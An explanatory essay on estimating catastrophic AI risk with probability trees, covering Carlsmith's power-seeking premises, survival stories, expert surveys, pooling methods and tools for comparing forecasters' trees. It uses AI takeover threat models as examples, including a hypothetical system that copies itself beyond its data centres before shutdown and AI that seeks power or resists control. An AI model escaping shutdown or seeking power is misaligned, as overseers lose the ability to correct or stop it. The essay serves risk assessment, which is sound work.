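A model of a cyberattack can end when the damage is done, but the sequence Sienicki and Sienicki describe continues through failed intervention to failed survival or recovery. There are no comparable records for these later steps. Entrenched power and gradual disempowerment are also hard to fit into a one-year model, since both depend on what happens over decades.

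Better data might not solve the problem. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect ways of getting evidence typically require someone to build powerful AI, which increases the risk if it is real. The paper sets out five conditions a model must meet to be informative about arguments for extinction from misaligned AI agents, and concludes that these conditions have important implications for how hard the risk is to assess.

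Jackson and colleagues note that a model covering only some scenarios tends to give a lower bound on the total risk. If the risk from those scenarios already exceeds what a government will accept, the total does too. But a low figure doesn't show that the system is safe, because the largest risk may be in a scenario that nobody modelled.

Touzet and colleagues studied nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that AI needs such guarantees too. Developers currently can't provide strong ones, because today's systems come from a training process that nobody fully understands rather than a design that engineers can check part by part.

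### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that analysts cannot establish a system's safety by assessing its parts separately. As Touzet and colleagues summarise her argument, safety is a property of the whole system. An accident can happen when every part does what its designers intended but the parts interact badly, and a fault tree that lists only broken parts would miss that kind of accident.

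Suppose the monitoring in the earlier example detects the dangerous system and alerts the engineer on duty. Hospitals rely on the system, so she needs a manager's approval to shut it down. The manager has seen several false alarms that month and sensibly asks for more evidence. By the time he approves the shutdown, the system has copied itself to computers that the data centres don't control, even though the monitoring, the engineer, the manager and the shutdown switch all worked as planned.

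System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method that this objection favours, looks for such cases directly. The analyst begins with the losses to prevent, then draws the system as a set of control loops. Each loop shows who or what gives instructions, what they control, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous:

- if nobody gave it;
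- if someone gave it in the wrong circumstances;
- if it came too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- if it stopped too soon or went on too long.

The analyst then works out how each dangerous case could arise. In the hospital example, the command to shut down the system comes too late because the manager has learned to distrust alarms. In Touzet and colleagues' example, an automated filter approves a disguised request for a laboratory procedure, people intervene too late, and a malicious user gets instructions for making a new pathogen.

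Touzet and colleagues accept that Leveson's argument rules out simply adding up the failure rates of separate parts. They respond by using methods that represent dependence, such as Bayesian networks. A builder can also make the interaction a separate event. Suppose approval comes too late in 20% of emergencies and the switch still fails in 10%, independently. The shutdown is then ineffective in 28% of emergencies (1 − 0.80 × 0.90). With the other probabilities unchanged, the risk of the top event rises from 1.07% to 3.0%.

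This reply works only for interactions that someone has noticed, and a diagram without loops still handles feedback badly. For example, if each false alarm makes the manager slower to approve the next shutdown, the 20% figure will change. STPA, by contrast, might turn up 50 dangerous instructions, but it gives no probabilities to show which matter most.

The objection is also weaker against a scenario tree than against a fault tree of broken equipment, because many nodes in a scenario tree are already decisions that people make with limited information. It makes sense to use STPA first to look for dangerous interactions, then add the important ones to the tree. In the hospital example, the tree would gain a node for whether the manager approves the shutdown in time, with a separate probability for a month full of false alarms.

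## Assigning probabilities to the branches

After settling the shape of the tree, the builder must assign a probability to each branch. Every probability after the first node is conditional, and people find conditional probabilities hard to give. To estimate how likely a loss of control is to be permanent, they have to imagine that control has already been lost, even if they doubt it ever will be.

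### A worked example

All the probabilities in this illustrative tree are invented. At the first branch, AI either automates most AI research (0.6) or does not. If it does, developers may lose control of their systems (0.2), and the loss may be irreversible (0.5). If they keep control, a small group may use the systems to seize power (0.1), and its power may last (0.5). Without automation, AI could still lead to one of the endpoints by another route (0.01), such as an engineered pandemic that nobody survives.

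It often helps to count imaginary worlds instead of multiplying decimals. For example, out of 1,000 worlds that start like ours, people might automate AI research in 600, lose control of AI in 120 of those, and never regain it in 60 of those 120.

| Path | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, control lost for good | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.060 | Permanent disempowerment |
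| Automation, control lost and regained | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.060 | Recovery |
| Automation, control kept, lasting seizure of power | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.024 | Entrenched power |
| Automation, control kept, temporary seizure of power | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.024 | Recovery |
| Automation, control kept, no seizure of power | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.432 | No catastrophe |
| No automation, another AI route | 0.4 × 0.01 | 0.004 | One of the endpoints |
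| No automation, no such route | 0.4 × 0.99 | 0.396 | No catastrophe |

The probabilities of the three paths that reach an endpoint add up to 8.8%, and lost control accounts for about two-thirds of that. The two recoveries add up to 8.4%, so this builder thinks a near miss is about as likely as a catastrophe.

The 0.8 in the third row is easy to forget. Omitting it would raise the probability of the path to entrenched power to 0.030, because the builder would also count seizures of power in worlds where developers had already lost control.

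### Two uncertain steps that move together

People sometimes say 0.5 because they can't choose between two very different views. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so that each averages 0.5. If the two uncertainties are independent, the chance that both steps happen is the average over four cases:

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.25

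If they move together, so that both probabilities are low or both are high, only two cases remain:

(0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.41

The multiplication rule still works, but 0.5 is the wrong number for the second step. Once the first step has happened, the chance that the high probabilities are the true ones rises from 50% to 90%. The second step's conditional probability is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

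The same thing could happen in the worked example. Suppose the builder thinks advanced AI systems are equally likely to be easy or hard to correct. If they are easy to correct, she gives a loss of control a 5% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of being irreversible. If they are hard to correct, her figures are 35% and 80%. These average to 20% and 50%, the numbers in her tree. But the chance of an irreversible loss of control after automation is 14.5% (the average of 0.05 × 0.2 and 0.35 × 0.8), not the 10% her tree implies, and the total risk is 11.5% instead of 8.8%. She should have given the irreversibility branch a probability of 72.5%.

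An interviewer can check whether an expert has given a conditional probability by asking, "Suppose you learned that developers had lost control. What would you infer about the systems?" If the answer would change the expert's estimate for the next step, that estimate was not yet conditional on the loss of control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

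| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
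| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

If a tree treats permanent disempowerment as an endpoint, multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first five premises gives 5.4% for that endpoint. Carlsmith rounds his total for all six premises to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios with power-seeking AI that don't fit all six.

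In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, but the note announcing this gives no new figures for the premises. Even certainty about the first two would raise the product only to 9.9%, so he had probably grown more pessimistic about a later premise or about routes outside the chain, but readers can't tell which from the total. A builder who revises an estimate should record which branch changed as well as the new result.

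### The charge against long chains

Critics see in arguments like this one a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, named the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways in which a chain of premises might mislead. People may fail to update on the earlier premises, as in the example with 0.25 and 0.41. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the overall probability falls as premises are added. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get above 59% with five premises, or 12% with twenty. The conclusion may also be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

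He accepts the last point and treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. He replies to the other points that a short argument can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. A flaw in one method doesn't show that a single overall guess would be better.

Carlsmith also reworked the argument with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is weak evidence against the charge, because he was used to thinking in six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. The totals are also slightly inconsistent. The short version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every case in the long version and more, and its total should be at least 5.1%. The difference hardly matters here, since his low and high figures for the premises produce totals from about 1% to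 40%, but comparing versions this way would catch larger errors.

A fairer test would randomly assign people to the three-premise or six-premise version. If the six-premise group's totals were much lower, the length of the chain would be affecting the answers. Until someone runs that test, a builder can reduce the problem by describing the world at each step before asking for a number. She can also leave out steps that nobody would dispute. A step that everyone considers 98% likely adds little to the tree, and people may put it at 90% when asked, which makes the total too low.

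### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from what could go right. They describe four "survival stories" and discuss the main difficulty with each:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress and the money going into AI count against this.
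- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. Every country would have to join, although each could gain by carrying on.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. But they may compete with people for resources and resist being controlled.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals. Safety measures would have to keep pace with AI for thousands of years.

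Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first story fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues calculate this probability for several imaginary people. The table gives the chance that each story succeeds if the ones above it have failed.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
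|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

They conclude that the risk is significant, at least 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% can estimate the risk at below 5% only by giving alignment and oversight together a more than 75% chance of preventing catastrophe if neither plateau occurs. This challenges people who dismiss the risk without saying what will prevent it.

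But the method also multiplies a chain of probabilities, so the number of steps can distort the result too. Someone who gives every story a 50% chance gets a 6.25% probability of doom with four stories and 0.4% with eight. The result also depends on how the stories are related. Imagine a reader who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right. She gives the technical plateau a 50% chance, like the moderate optimist, but her probability of doom is 33% (the average of 0.01% and 65.6%) rather than 6.25%, because if the first story failed, she would start to suspect that the pessimist was right about the rest.

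### Are the stories exhaustive?

In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung objects that humanity might survive in a way that isn't on the list. In his example, there are many superhuman AI systems, some or all with goals that conflict with ours, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity survives even though AI hasn't plateaued, the systems aren't aligned, and people aren't overseeing them.

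Adding a scenario called "anything else" would make the list complete, but Dung doesn't think this solves the problem, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't considered. A tree still needs such a branch for its probabilities to add up to 1, but its probability is little more than a guess.

An estimate of doom based on survival stories will be too high if it leaves some of those stories out, while an estimate like Carlsmith's will be too low if it leaves out routes to catastrophe. Dung therefore recommends using both methods, the first for an upper bound and the second for a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is above her upper bound, at least one of her estimates must be wrong.

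In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound in principle, and they are willing to add a fifth story for competing AI systems. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They say that someone working out whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will rarely miss the real reason for an absence. The analogy is weak because we have long experience of why people miss parties and none of surviving advanced AI. Arithmetic is a better argument for their view. If a missing story has a 20% chance of saving humanity when the other four fail, including it lowers the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to 5%. The story would need a 50% chance to halve the figure.

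The two bounds must also refer to the same outcome. Carlsmith's 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are close, but they refer to different outcomes. Carlsmith's estimate covers only power-seeking AI and stops in 2070. The 6.25%, from Cappelen and colleagues, covers the next few thousand years and includes misuse by terrorists. It excludes a future in which AI systems rule politically but leave people free in their personal lives, which the tree here would treat as permanent disempowerment if people could never take back control.

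### Delphi and the MIT survey

Delphi is a method of questioning a group of experts in rounds. Each expert answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, and the experts can revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and sharing reasons can remove disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently.

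Saeri and colleagues used this method for MIT's survey, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three. The survey covered 24 risks, but experts rated the severity of only the ones they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They rated a risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030.

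They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are, without further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The survey deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
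|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for the risk from power centralisation under business as usual is 12.1% to 24.8%. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. On the experts' average estimates, mitigations would reduce the risk from power centralisation by about two-fifths, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics. One participant explained that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to benefit from it, and that technical measures alone can't easily change this.

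A tree builder shouldn't copy the 18% onto a branch for entrenched power, because the survey's category is broader. It includes growing inequality as well as concentrated power, a loss of more than $100 billion counts as catastrophic, and control doesn't have to outlast the people who established it. The gap between the two scenarios is more useful, as a rough guide to how much the branch's probability should change if governments act.

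The probabilities for different risks can't be combined either. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way because they didn't ask about joint probabilities and expect the outcomes to be correlated. If all the catastrophes tended to happen together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

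An average can also hide a split, because a panel's average is 18% if everyone says 18%, but also if a fifth of its members say 70% and the rest say 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophic harm, and that power centralisation was among the risks with more disagreement. They add that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts. A builder who runs a small Delphi on her own tree should therefore keep every individual answer, including those from people who didn't move towards the group's view.

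### Combining several people's estimates

Suppose three people put the chance of permanent disempowerment at 1%, 5% and 30%. The simplest ways to combine these estimates are the average and the median. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests logarithmic pooling for experts who have assessed the same evidence. With equal weights, this method converts the three probabilities to odds, takes the cube root of their product and converts the result back to a probability.

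| Method | Result | Result if the lowest estimate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 12% | 11.7% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 5.8% | 1.3% |

The average depends heavily on the most worried person, while logarithmic pooling can depend just as heavily on the most confident sceptic. If one person says zero, the pooled figure is zero whatever the others say. That seems a poor way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, unless the sceptic has very good reasons. The median is stable, but it would stay at 5% even if the highest estimate rose from 30% to 90%. It makes sense to report more than one of these figures, along with the individual estimates.

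Pooling can be wrong when each expert has separate evidence. Lohn considers two experts who put the risk at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent and we start from even odds, Bayes' theorem gives a combined probability of 4.2%, lower than either estimate, because each expert has a different reason to think catastrophe unlikely. Logarithmic pooling would give 17%. But if the experts have only read the same articles, the Bayesian calculation counts the same reasons twice. People who work on AI risk read much of the same literature, so pooling is usually the safer choice.

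When several people assign probabilities, the builder should work out each person's tree separately and combine only the results. Say one person gives each of two steps a 10% chance and another gives each 90%. Their results are 1% and 81%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers at each branch first would give 50% twice, and a result of 25%. Averaging by branch treats the disagreements as unrelated, when one person is more pessimistic throughout.

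### When the direct answer differs from the product

Suppose the builder of the worked example had estimated the total risk at 20% before drawing her tree, but the tree gives 8.8%. Neither figure is automatically right. If she raises the branch probabilities until they produce 20%, she loses what she could have learned from the difference.

An interviewer can ask where the other 11.2 percentage points come from. She might answer that people could gradually hand over so much authority that they can't take it back, even though no developer loses control of a system and no group seizes power. That possibility belongs on the path with a probability of 0.432, which the tree counts as safe. To explain the whole gap, it would need a 26% chance of happening given that path. If she thinks 10% is about right, the tree's total rises to 13.1%, and she still has to explain the remaining 6.9 points or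 drop them from her estimate.

The gap may have other causes. She may have had a wider endpoint in mind when she said 20%, or given branch probabilities without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. If her direct answer is the lower one, she may feel the story is too specific to come true. Carlsmith has this doubt about his own argument and says he tried, "hazily", to allow for it in his premises. If his premises already allow for it, lowering the total further for the same reason would count the doubt twice.

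She may also doubt the tree itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound, the probability of a catastrophe X is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The chance that an argument is flawed matters most when its estimate is very low. Suppose the strong optimist's argument for 0.01% has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it is (both figures are invented). The risk is then 0.51%, about fifty times the original estimate. The same doubt would raise the worked example's 8.8% only to 8.9%.

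If a gap remains after all this, the builder should record both numbers. Forcing them to agree won't show whether the direct answer reflects knowledge she can't put into words or is just a habit.

### Evidence instead of probability

Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability is often the wrong answer to a question about AI catastrophe. Risk analysts distinguish randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the sides. Lohn argues that probability describes randomness well, but that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

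His example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Only one side in six is known to have a star, so the Belief in a star, his term for the degree to which the evidence supports it, is 1/6. Two sides are known to be blank, which leaves four that could have a star, so its Plausibility is 4/6. Someone using only the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

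For AI, an expert would divide 1 into three parts: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

This can change how a disagreement looks. Lohn takes a sceptical group that puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a worried group that puts it at 25%. The sceptics might have C = 0.0005, N = 0.4995 and I = 0.5, while the worried group has C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998. Both groups would see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, but the sceptics would see far more evidence that it won't. Nobody asked the groups for these figures, so the example shows only that such a disagreement is possible. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

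### What the alternative loses

The results depend heavily on how an analyst fills in the three parts. Lohn's two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's assessment is ignorance, combining them gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the result depends on the rule used to combine them. Yager's rule, which counts conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Dempster's rule, which spreads the conflict across the other parts, gives 4.2% for both. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be putting numbers on something unknowable.

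Multiplying ranges along a path makes them proportionally wider. Suppose a builder uses Belief and Plausibility as rough lower and upper limits, although Lohn warns that they aren't always limits on a probability. She might put automation between 0.5 and 0.9, loss of control between 0.05 and 0.6, and irreversibility between 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the whole path then ranges from about 0.5% to 49%. That range may honestly reflect what she knows, but it does little to help a government decide how much to spend on preventing that outcome.

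Governments have to make decisions about AI even though its risks are uncertain. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that rough and contested probabilities from experts are unavoidable whenever someone has to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning. Touzet and colleagues agree with Lohn that most of the uncertainty about AI comes from lack of knowledge, but think that tracing paths from hazard to harm and estimating their likelihood can reduce that uncertainty.

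It makes sense to keep a probability on each branch and write the evidence for and against beside it. Two people may both give an irreversible loss of control a 50% chance, one because she has strong evidence on each side (C = 0.45, N = 0.45, I = 0.1) and the other because he has almost none (C = 0.01, N = 0.01, I = 0.98). Their trees give the same result today, but if researchers later showed that they could reliably recover a system that had escaped its developers, his estimate should probably fall much further than hers.

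## Comparing two people's trees

The worked example in the last section gives a total risk of 8.8%. If someone else's tree gives 5.7%, agreeing on the branch where the two trees differ most may hardly change either total, or may push the totals further apart.

### How far one node moves the total

Sensitivity is how far the conclusion moves when one node changes and the others stay the same. Suppose the builder raises the chance that developers lose control from 20% to 30%. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, people automate AI research in 600, and 60 of those move from "control kept" to "control lost". In those 60 worlds, the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% (a 10% chance that a group seizes power, times a 50% chance that its power lasts) to 50%. That adds 27 catastrophes, so the total risk rises by 2.7 percentage points.

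Adding 0.1 to each node in turn is a poor way to rank them. The chance of a catastrophe without automation has the biggest effect, 4 points, but only because 0.1 is ten times the builder's estimate for that node. A better way is to ask her for a low and a high estimate for each node and see how far the total moves between them. The ranges below are invented.

| Node | Estimate | Effect of adding 0.1 | Plausible range | Effect of the whole range |
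|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research | 0.6 | 1.3 points | 0.4 to 0.8 | 5.2 points |
| Developers lose control | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 10.8 |
| The loss is irreversible | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 6.0 |
| A small group seizes power | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 6.7 |
| The group's power lasts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Another AI route, without automation | 0.01 | 4.0 | 0.001 to 0.03 | 1.2 |

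Changing one node at a time doesn't show the effect of changing two together. With the builder's earlier figures for AI systems that are hard to correct, setting loss of control to 35% adds 4.1 points and setting irreversibility to 80% adds 3.6, but setting both adds 10.4.

### A colleague who differs on two nodes

Suppose a colleague uses the same tree and agrees with the builder on every node but two. He thinks developers are much less likely to lose control (0.02 instead of 0.2), but that a group that seizes power is more likely to keep it (0.8 instead of 0.5). His total is

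0.6 × (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.057

The gap between them is 3.1 points. If he persuades her that seized power would probably last, and she changes her 0.5 to 0.8, her total rises to 10.2%. The gap then widens to 4.5 points, although they now disagree about only one node.

| | Seized power lasts: 0.5 | Seized power lasts: 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Control lost: 0.2 | 8.8% (the builder) | 10.2% |
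| Control lost: 0.02 | 3.9% | 5.7% (her colleague) |

Agreeing on one premise doesn't always bring two people's conclusions closer. Here, the two original disagreements partly cancelled out, so removing one left the full effect of the other. If she had instead adopted his figure for loss of control, her total would have fallen to 3.9%, below his, and the gap would have narrowed to 1.8 points.

Comparing totals also hides a disagreement about which catastrophe is more likely. She gives permanent disempowerment a 6% chance and entrenched power 2.4%, while he gives them 0.6% and 4.7%. Two people could disagree this way even with identical totals, so it makes sense to compare the trees endpoint by endpoint before comparing totals.

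### The map of the doom debate

In 2026, a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, published an online map for comparisons of this kind. The team wanted a structure that people could accept whatever they thought of AI, so they relied on splits that cover every possibility without overlapping. The user chooses a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The map then has four branching points:

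- whether AI makes the danger more likely;
- if so, whether most of the danger comes from one dominant AI system or from several;
- if it comes from one, whether that system has an internal model of the catastrophe, so that it could in principle foresee it;
- if it does, whether it expects its actions to cause the catastrophe or causes it by mistake.

For each branch, the user estimates how likely the world is to match it, and how likely the catastrophe is if it does. The team itself found the exercise useful, because they had assumed that a dangerous AI would want the catastrophe, and the last split made them take mistakes by well-meaning systems more seriously.

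The map's sensitivity tool calculates how fast the total changes with each number. Its crux tool compares two people's estimates and shows, for each node, how the gap between their totals would change if either person adopted the other's figure. A bar to the right means the gap would narrow, and a bar to the left means it would widen. In the team's example, A gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if the danger comes from several AI systems, and B gives 15%. If A adopts B's figure, A's total moves 2.2 points towards B's. If B adopts A's, B's total moves 2.4 points towards A's. The effects differ because A gives that branch a probability of about 44% and B about 48%.

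The map also includes ready-made portraits of public figures' views. An AI model estimated the numbers from public statements, and the people portrayed have not endorsed them. A crux between two portraits may therefore reflect how the model interpreted two people's statements, and only those people can say whether they hold the premises attributed to them.

Readers complained about missing nodes. One wanted nodes for whether AI progress would be slow or fast, whether current safety techniques would keep working, and whether governments would take the danger seriously. Another said his estimate depended mostly on a treaty banning dangerous AI and on how hard it is to make AI safe. Both thought the nodes about what the AI knows were irrelevant. A team member replied that some parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

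A missing node does more harm to the comparison than to either person's total. Suppose two people agree that the danger is equally likely to come from one AI system or from several, and that in either case the risk is 5% with a treaty and 25% without one. One gives the treaty an 80% chance and the other 20%, so their totals are 9% and 21%. On a map with no treaty node, they would appear to disagree by 12 percentage points about how dangerous a single AI is, and by the same amount about how dangerous several are. The crux tool would then list both questions as disagreements, even though they agree on both.

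### A tree built around society

One member of the team objected to the structure itself and built a rival version. In an early draft of the team's tree, the branch about what an AI model can do had a dozen nodes, while the branch about the world around it had two. The rival version starts with the world and asks what makes it vulnerable, treating AI as one of several things that could push it towards catastrophe. Its formula is

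P(doom) = P(M) × P(C) × P(L)

M means that the conditions that endanger people can change, C means that AI is powerful enough to change them, and L ("lock-in") means that these conditions get worse faster than society can correct them.

If two people both give 90% to each of the first two factors, but one gives lock-in 10% and the other 60%, their totals are 8.1% and 48.6%, and they can see that they disagree about whether institutions can keep up. The team's map has no node for that question, and the rival version has none for what an AI system wants or expects. Either tree can accommodate any probabilities, but each gives some disagreements their own node and hides others inside broader nodes, so choosing a shared tree already involves a judgment about which disagreements matter.

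The results of the two trees aren't comparable either. The map estimates the chance of an event within a period, while the rival version estimates the chance that the world is on a worsening course. Such a course could reverse after five years, so the rival version's "lock-in" doesn't meet the test of permanence used here. The three factors also need to be conditional on one another, which the formula doesn't show.

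### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, which produced the medians of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

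The participants argued on a forum for eight weeks. Each also had a fortnightly video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median member of the worried group spent 31. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and allowed about an hour each for four questions.

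The groups' medians had started at 25% and 0.10%, so they hardly converged. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the worried group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

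The omission matters because it concerns the shape of the tree. A worried participant described the sceptics' reasoning as "default-success", meaning that they list the steps to extinction and multiply the probabilities. The participant's own side reasoned by "default-failure", listing the steps to survival instead. With five steps, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, the risk is 17% if the steps lead to extinction and 83% if they lead to survival. Comparing the probabilities on one list won't settle a disagreement about which list to write.

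### Measuring whether an answer would narrow the gap

The value of information measures how much one person expects to learn from a question. To find questions that would bring two people together, the study used a second measure, the value of discrimination. It begins with the disagreement between two probabilities, a and b, for the same endpoint:

J(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before. The value of discrimination is the amount by which an answer would reduce this disagreement on average:

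VOD = J(now) − [w × J(if yes) + (1 − w) × J(if no)]

The weight w is a compromise between the two people's probabilities of a yes. It equals the square root of the product of their odds, converted back to a probability. The question should narrow the disagreement if its VOD is positive and widen it if its VOD is negative.

The builder and her colleague could ask whether developers will lose control after automating AI research. Allowing for the chance of automation, she puts the probability at 12% and he puts it at 1.2%, so w is 3.9%. If developers do lose control, both put the risk of an endpoint at 50%, so they no longer disagree. If developers don't, her risk falls to 3.2% and his to 5.2%, so he becomes the more worried of the two. On average, learning the answer would remove about a third of their disagreement.

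No question in the study did nearly as well for a typical pair. The best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Blake and Yael (the study's aliases) were the median pair:

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
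| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

With w at 22%, the question would remove 5.35% of their disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues say this would narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48. They seem to have applied the percentage from the logarithmic measure to the gap in points, because averaging the two possible gaps directly gives about 21.7.

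Even this small reduction depends on whose probability of a yes we use. At Yael's own 31.5%, her two conditional figures average back to 22.9%, as they must if she is consistent, so she should expect the gap to stay the same. Blake thinks a no is more likely than Yael does, so he should expect the gap to shrink by about 1.8 points. A question is most likely to bring two people's forecasts closer if they expect different answers but agree on what each answer would mean. Such questions are rare among people who disagree widely. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if one question could close most of the gap, they would probably disagree less already.

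### What the near-term questions could settle

The study calculated this measure for all 121 pairings of a sceptic with a worried participant. The table gives the median for some of the questions, which run to 2030 unless otherwise stated.

| Question | Expected effect on the disagreement |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | Narrows by 5.35% |
| A robot assembles a complex model car from written instructions | Narrows by 2.81% |
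| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Narrows by 2.11% |
| AI writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | None |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI development of at least six months | Widens by 1.48% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | Widens by 1.95% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in one year before 2070 | Widens by 5.34% |
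| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Widens by 10.33% |

The METR question was the best available for 49 of the 121 pairs, but most of the agreement expected from it would come from a no, as years passed without the finding. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but gave a yes only a 1% chance. The worried group's median would fall from 25% to about 23% after a no. These forecasts date from spring 2023, so anyone using the question now would need new ones.

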